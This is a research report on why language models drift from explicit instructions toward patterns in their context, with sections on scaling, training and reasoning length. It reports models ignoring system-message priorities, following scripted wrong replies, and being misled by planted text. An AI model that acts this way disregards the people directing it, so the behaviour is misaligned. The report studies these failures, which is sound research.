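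| Source of priority | Conflict detected | Higher-priority demand won, where detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System message over user | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Majority over minority | 16.4% | 71.7% |

The model detected conflicts between the system message and the user more often than conflicts involving a supposed majority, but it rarely resolved them in favour of the system message (10.9%). It followed the supposed majority much more often (71.7%). Detection here means only opposite signs on one token, which is a loose use of the word, but the difference between the two rates is large.

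Neither demand here is a simple habit, so a copying circuit did not cause the model's failure to respect a priority. Zeng's probes also used almost unrelated directions for the two kinds of conflict, which suggests that the model has no general instruction-ranking mechanism for an older layer to override.

Zeng's attempt to correct the problem was inconclusive. Zeng added a vector that should have made the model treat a system message more like a majority opinion. When asked for the capital of China, the model wrote shorter answers as the vector grew stronger, whether the system message or the user demanded brevity. Zeng interprets this as the model following instructions better, regardless of who gives them. But the vector could equally have made the model write less in general, and in one of the two cases a random vector also shortened the answers.

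### Context as evidence about the next word

In the layered picture, something inside the model gets overridden, but there is a rival account in which a single process produces the output. On this account, a language model estimates what text comes next, and everything in the prompt is evidence for that estimate. An instruction to write "USA" is evidence that the assistant will write "USA", and three replies of "EU" are evidence that this assistant doesn't follow instructions. If the replies outweigh the instruction, the model predicts "EU". The output then departs from the instruction even though no part of the model has overridden another.

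Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this into a formula. Let *c* be one hypothesis about the text, for instance that the assistant has a certain personality, and *c*′ its opposite. After reading a prompt *x*, the model's log odds are:

log [P(*c* | *x*) / P(*c*′ | *x*)] = log [P(*c*) / P(*c*′)] + log [P(*x* | *c*) / P(*x* | *c*′)]

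The first term on the right is the model's prior belief, and the second is the weight of the evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the instruction in the "EU" conversations leaves the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of an obedient assistant, and a disobedient one is 20 times as likely to write "EU". After one contradicting turn, the odds are 5 to 1 and the model writes "USA" 83% of the time. After two, they are 1 to 4 and it writes "USA" 20% of the time. A sudden collapse after two or three turns can therefore happen without a special circuit.

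Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on prompts of up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist would. They assumed that each example counts for somewhat less than the one before. They also pushed the model towards or away from the personality by adding a vector to its internal state, which in their account changes the formula's first term. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the predicted S-shaped curves closely, and the added vector shifted the curves as expected. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on settings not used for fitting.

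The close fit doesn't refute the circuit account. If each "EU" leads copying heads to add a little more to the logit of "EU", softmax will turn the steadily growing difference in logits into an S-shaped probability curve too. Adding a vector would also shift this curve. The formula describes what the model computes, while the circuits describe how it does so, and copying heads might be the components that weigh this kind of evidence.

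The accounts still make different predictions about repeated text. If the model weighs evidence, its response should depend on what the repetition implies, but if a copying habit controls the response, it should depend on the repeated words themselves, whatever they imply.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

One test keeps the words and changes what they imply. Camassa and Shiller did this by telling models that the earlier replies were fixed in advance, and most models improved but few recovered fully. Goworek and Dubossarsky's result with the sentence about a real mouse also favours the evidence account. A further test would put "EU" into the prompt equally often, but in a list the user pasted in for another purpose. Such a list is not evidence of how the assistant behaves, so any rise in "EU" answers would point to copying.

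Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a word's appearance in a text is evidence that it will appear again. Godey and Artzi report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular collection of training text have appeared earlier in the same stretch of 4,000 tokens. Many of these must be common words such as "the", but a good predictor should still raise the probability of almost any word it has just seen. When putting "Promotion" before a question about mangoes makes the model more likely to output that word, the model may be applying a sound general rule where it doesn't help. To show that entrainment is more than this, a researcher would have to compare the rise in probability with how often such words recur in similar text. If the model overestimates the chance of recurrence, the evidence from repetition can't fully explain the rise.

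The opposite approach is to keep the implication and change the words. The scripted replies could alternate between "EU", "the European Union" and "Europe's union of states". An assistant that gives these answers is as disobedient as one that always writes "EU", so compliance should fall about as fast if the evidence account is right. It should stay much higher if exact copying causes the drop. Camassa and Shiller's conditions with varied answers can't distinguish between these explanations, because they changed more than the wording.

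Feucht and colleagues' method would make this more precise. When its token-copying heads are switched off, a model still copies the meaning of a text but loses the exact wording. If switching off those heads in an "EU" conversation made the model return to "USA", exact copying would have caused the override. If the model wrote "the European Union", it would have come to represent this as the right sort of answer, and the token-copying heads would only have supplied the spelling.

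A researcher could also look for a switch, like the one Minder and colleagues found, between following an instruction and following the earlier replies, and measure its value as the contradicting turns accumulate. If the evidence account is right, the value should drift towards the earlier replies as the output changes. If the value stayed firmly on the side of the instruction while the model wrote "EU", that would be the clearest sign of an override by something further downstream.

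The evidence account has the most trouble explaining cases where the model has just written the right answer and rejected the wrong one. After a statement that every answer from now on should be "USA", ordinary text would continue with "USA". The Hermes model's "EU" is therefore a poor prediction as well as a failure to follow instructions, unless the model had learned to predict replies that don't match the assistant's reasoning. Answer thrashing is similar, although a long run of slips eventually becomes evidence that more will follow. That evidence can't explain the first slip after a correction, so that slip is the one to examine for a circuit acting against the rest of the model.

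## Whether larger models are less affected

Larger models predict text better, but good prediction requires both copying and suppressing copying when it would be wrong. Adding parameters could therefore strengthen the tendency to copy, the ability to suppress it, or both. Measurements of contextual entrainment across model sizes show signs of both.

### False statements and random words

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) repeated Niu and colleagues' experiment on seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 4.3 million prompts. The text before "The capital of Germany is" could be a false statement that names Munich, a true statement about France and Paris, an unrelated fact such as "Dolphins are mammals", or a single random word such as "Telescope". They then ran the same test on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12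 billion parameters.

They fitted the results with a power law:

E(*N*) = *a* × *N*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the rise in the stray word's logit, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The effect grows with model size if *b* is positive and shrinks if *b* is negative.

| Text before the question | Rise in logit, Cerebras-GPT 111M | Rise in logit, Cerebras-GPT 13B | *b*, Cerebras-GPT | *b*, Pythia |
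| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statement about the subject | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| True statement about another subject | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Unrelated true statement | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |

Under this law, increasing the parameters tenfold always multiplies the effect by 10^*b*. With the Cerebras-GPT exponents, this factor is about 1.65 for a random word and 0.47 for a false statement. If a random word adds 1 logit in a model with 1 billion parameters, it should add about 1.65 in one with 10 billion. A false statement that adds 5 logits in the smaller model should add about 2.3 in the larger one.

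The larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text, so their trends mix the effects of size and data. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text. Their exponents are closer to zero but have the same signs, so the extra text can't be the whole cause of the Cerebras-GPT trends.

Extending these curves to much larger models would be risky. In Cerebras-GPT, most of the change had happened by 2.7 billion parameters. From there to 13 billion, the formula predicts a 41% increase for random words and a 40% decrease for false statements, but the measured changes were 12% and 7%. The Pythia trends, however, continued up to the largest model.

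Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy more from the prompt but also filter out more content that conflicts with what they learned in training. Only meaningful text can trigger the filter, so larger models would copy random words more. This explanation fits the data, but they did not examine any attention heads. The filter would also have to detect more than falsehoods, because the true statement about Paris lost influence too. A larger model may be better at detecting that Paris answers a different question.

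### A stronger pull can still leave a safer answer

The paper describes the largest models as twice as prone to copying arbitrary words as the smallest. That is true of the change in the logit, but not of the answers. What decides the answer is the correct word's lead over the stray one, which the paper also gives for Cerebras-GPT:

| Text before the question | 111M, lead without the text | 111M, lead with it | 13B, lead without the text | 13B, lead with it |
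| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statement about the subject | 0.97 | −5.53 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| True statement about another subject | 1.62 | −4.09 | 4.93 | 4.37 |
| Unrelated true statement | 6.30 | 3.33 | 10.40 | 5.96 |
| Random word | 6.27 | 5.54 | 10.42 | 8.24 |

With a random word present, the correct answer lost 0.73 logits in the smallest model and 2.18 in the largest. But the correct answer started with a much bigger lead in the largest model and still finished further ahead. The largest model was less likely than the smallest to write "Telescope", even though the word affected it more.

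The lead may be larger partly because logits are more spread out in general. The random word still removed a growing share of the original lead, from 12% to 21%. An unrelated true statement consistently removed a little under half of it, so the positive exponent for that reduction may be weak evidence about copying.

False statements affected whether the correct word scored higher than the false one. On average, the false word scored higher in all six Cerebras-GPT models below 13 billion parameters, and the correct word scored higher only in the largest model.

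These prompts ask for facts, which larger models know better. That knowledge doesn't help a model follow an instruction to answer every question with "USA". If copying strengthens more with size than the instruction's contribution does, a larger model could break the instruction more often. Kukreja and colleagues included no instructions, so they did not test this.

### Why another study found a different trend

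Liu and Chu also found that true statements about another subject have less influence on larger models. But they found that the influence of false statements increases slightly with model size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found a fourfold decrease.

The two studies measured different things. Kukreja and colleagues tracked one word, in the answer position. Liu and Chu averaged over a whole sentence, so for "Tokyo is part of France" most of the score comes from words that aren't false.

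The starting probabilities could matter as well. Suppose the false statement raises "France" to 50% in both a small and a large model. If the small model starts at 1% and the large one, being more accurate about geography, starts at 0.1%, the shifts are 3.9 and 6.2 nats. The large model appears more entrained, although both reach the same probability. With true statements, the large model would appear less entrained, because it gives them a higher probability to begin with. More accurate starting probabilities could therefore produce both of Liu and Chu's trends without any change in copying, though nobody has checked this.

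The models differ too. Liu and Chu used newer families, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. They had no random-word condition, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding that plain copying gets stronger.

A third study's results match Kukreja's on false statements, at least for some model families. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) told models falsehoods such as "The capital of France is London" and then asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted only facts that the model knew beforehand. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models accepted the falsehood less often, but instruction-tuned Qwen3 models accepted it at a high rate at every size.

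Wording also mattered. "Remember that London is the capital of France" shifted models' answers towards "London" more than "My brother believes the capital of France is London" did. In Gemma 3 and the tuned Qwen3 models, such differences tended to grow with model size. This supports the view that larger models take into account what a sentence implies, since a copying head could copy "London" from either sentence.

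### Learning a rule from wrong labels

Unlike a false statement, which gives the model one wrong fact, a list of wrongly labelled examples can teach it a wrong rule. Older evidence suggests that larger models learn such rules more readily.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 32 examples of a two-way classification, such as reviews marked positive or negative, and swapped some or all of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the swap would fall below 50%. With every label swapped, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. A perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did not fall below the level of random guessing.

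Following swapped labels is a useful ability when the swap is deliberate. A user might define "positive" as a code for complaints, and a model that can't set aside the word's usual meaning would fail at that task. Larger models also did better when the labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", which suggests that they learned the rule from the examples.

The ability to learn a task from examples becomes a liability when the examples are mistakes, because a run of bad labels, French translations or an agent's own errors can redefine the task. The prompts with swapped labels contained no instruction against following the examples, so a model that followed those labels was not overriding an instruction.

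Later results are consistent with this. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched inverted sentiment labels 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another, which is about chance. The paper puts more weight on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate must be zero for any model because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

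Training can make a model of a given size rely more or less on its examples. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31% with all labels swapped, while their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the lost ability to follow swapped labels at every size tested, although that training contained no swapped labels.

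### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

Written reasoning lets a model do more computation per answer without adding parameters, so its effects may differ from those of increasing model size. Turning on reasoning greatly improved compliance in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, but more reasoning is not always better.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which nine reasoning models did worse as they reasoned for longer. In the controlled setup, they asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural setup, they did not specify an amount, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. The natural setup is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

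Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In the natural setup with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95%. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

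Another version, which resembles the altered riddles, gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. They did worse with more reasoning, which they used to develop the memorised solution. Adding distractors improved accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the famous problem harder to recognise.

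Longer reasoning also made some models worse at predicting students' grades. Opus 4 came to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models a few solved examples largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, models tended to be less accurate when they reasoned longer without being asked to, but asking for more reasoning gave mixed results and sometimes helped.

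The most relevant results for overrides are in the appendix, where Gema and colleagues gave tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. Several of these tasks set an explicit instruction against a habit:

| Task | Effect of more reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| End a saying with a different word | o3 and o4-mini improved; Sonnet 4 got worse when reasoning was turned on, then held steady |
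| Repeat a sentence with its mistakes | All three improved |
| Use a redefined symbol | Sonnet 4 improved; the other two were stable |
| Break a repeating pattern | Sonnet 4 improved |

Reasoning helped or made little difference, except for Sonnet 4 on the sayings. Tasks that had become harder for larger models did not generally become harder with longer reasoning, which is good evidence that model size and reasoning length are separate variables. In these tasks, the model can also restate an instruction as it reasons, whereas the fruit-counting prompt didn't include an instruction about which parts to ignore.

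*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) confirms that misleading material is a weak point. It added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or purpose-written misleading text to 11 existing tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8, 62.5 and 48.0 respectively. With such material in the prompt, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Harder cases may have caused both, as in Gema's natural setup.

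Models of the same size also differ in their tendency to abandon a right answer as they keep reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked when models abandoned correct answers and found that R1-32B benefited from extra reasoning for longer than s1-32B did. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes overthinking that leads to wrong answers from overthinking that only wastes time, since shortening a model's reasoning to save money won't necessarily prevent the errors.

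A habit such as copying should usually produce the same wrong answer each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent models' errors are by asking each question at least 30 times. A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong option, and partly variance if its choices change between attempts.

They found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. Among answers to the same question, the longer half was less consistent than the shorter half but about as accurate. Asking for more reasoning improved accuracy. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. This is weak evidence that fixed habits cause a smaller share of errors on hard questions as models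 grow. However, a habit that makes two answers almost equally likely would also make the output vary.

### Size, training and reasoning across the cases

The habits examined in this report respond differently to the three variables:

| Case | More parameters | Later training | Reasoning before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier replies contradict the instruction | Worse in three of four comparisons within a family | Preference training helped | Large gains in both models tested |
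| Stray words and statements | False statements usually pull less, random words more | Instruction tuning reduced wrong answers but hardly changed the pull | Not tested on the same prompts |
| Familiar sayings | Worse, then partly better | No controlled comparison | Mostly better |
| Order of answer options | No steady trend in Qwen3 | Not compared by stage | Smaller bias in most models |
| Writing a rejected answer | No controlled comparison | Wrongly scored problems are a likely cause | Happens during the reasoning |
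| Repeating a failed call | Less copying in one family | Preference training helped in games | No controlled comparison |
| Long records of actions | Less copying of frequent actions | Reinforcement learning helped with short histories | Helped when old reasoning was left out |

The first row compares Camassa and Shiller's averages within two model families. With fixed outputs, the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models complied less often than the smaller ones. With task-based instructions, the larger Gemma did better and the larger Qwen did worse. Two families are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger models are less affected. General ability also predicted compliance poorly in that experiment.

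The results for tool calls look more encouraging. Gumaan found that larger SmolLM2 models copied less, but the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the effects of model size and training. Misleading text cut the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model by 43.9% and that of a 30-billion-parameter one by 40.5%, so more than seven times the parameters did little to reduce the damage. Training a small model helped considerably. Reinforcement learning raised a different 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the same misleading prompts from 24.6 to 31.5 when the researchers rewarded only correct answers, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded finding the useful information in the prompt. But the training may also have improved the model's general ability, so some of the gain may not come from resisting the misleading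 text.

Preference training and reasoning have therefore worked better than increasing model size at preventing overrides of explicit instructions, but neither works in every case. Claude Opus 4.6 probably learned some of the answers it kept rejecting from training problems that were scored incorrectly, and long reasoning gives a model more of its own text to copy.

### The lack of controlled evidence on frontier models

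Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in little else. The Cerebras-GPT and Pythia families come close, but they are base models from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters. PaLM reached 540 billion, but it is older. Developers seldom publish the sizes of the leading commercial models, and they usually change the training data and methods with each release as well.

Comparisons between commercial models can therefore mislead. On the altered riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5, sold as a small model, did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, from a larger line. This is weak evidence that larger models do worse, because the two also belong to different generations and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than either.

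The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate than that of size or training, because users can often switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Camassa and Shiller's comparison of the two settings is among the best controlled evidence on recent models. No similar experiment has compared frontier models that differ only in size or training on prompts where a repeated pattern conflicts with an explicit instruction. Only the companies that train frontier models have the matched versions needed to run one.
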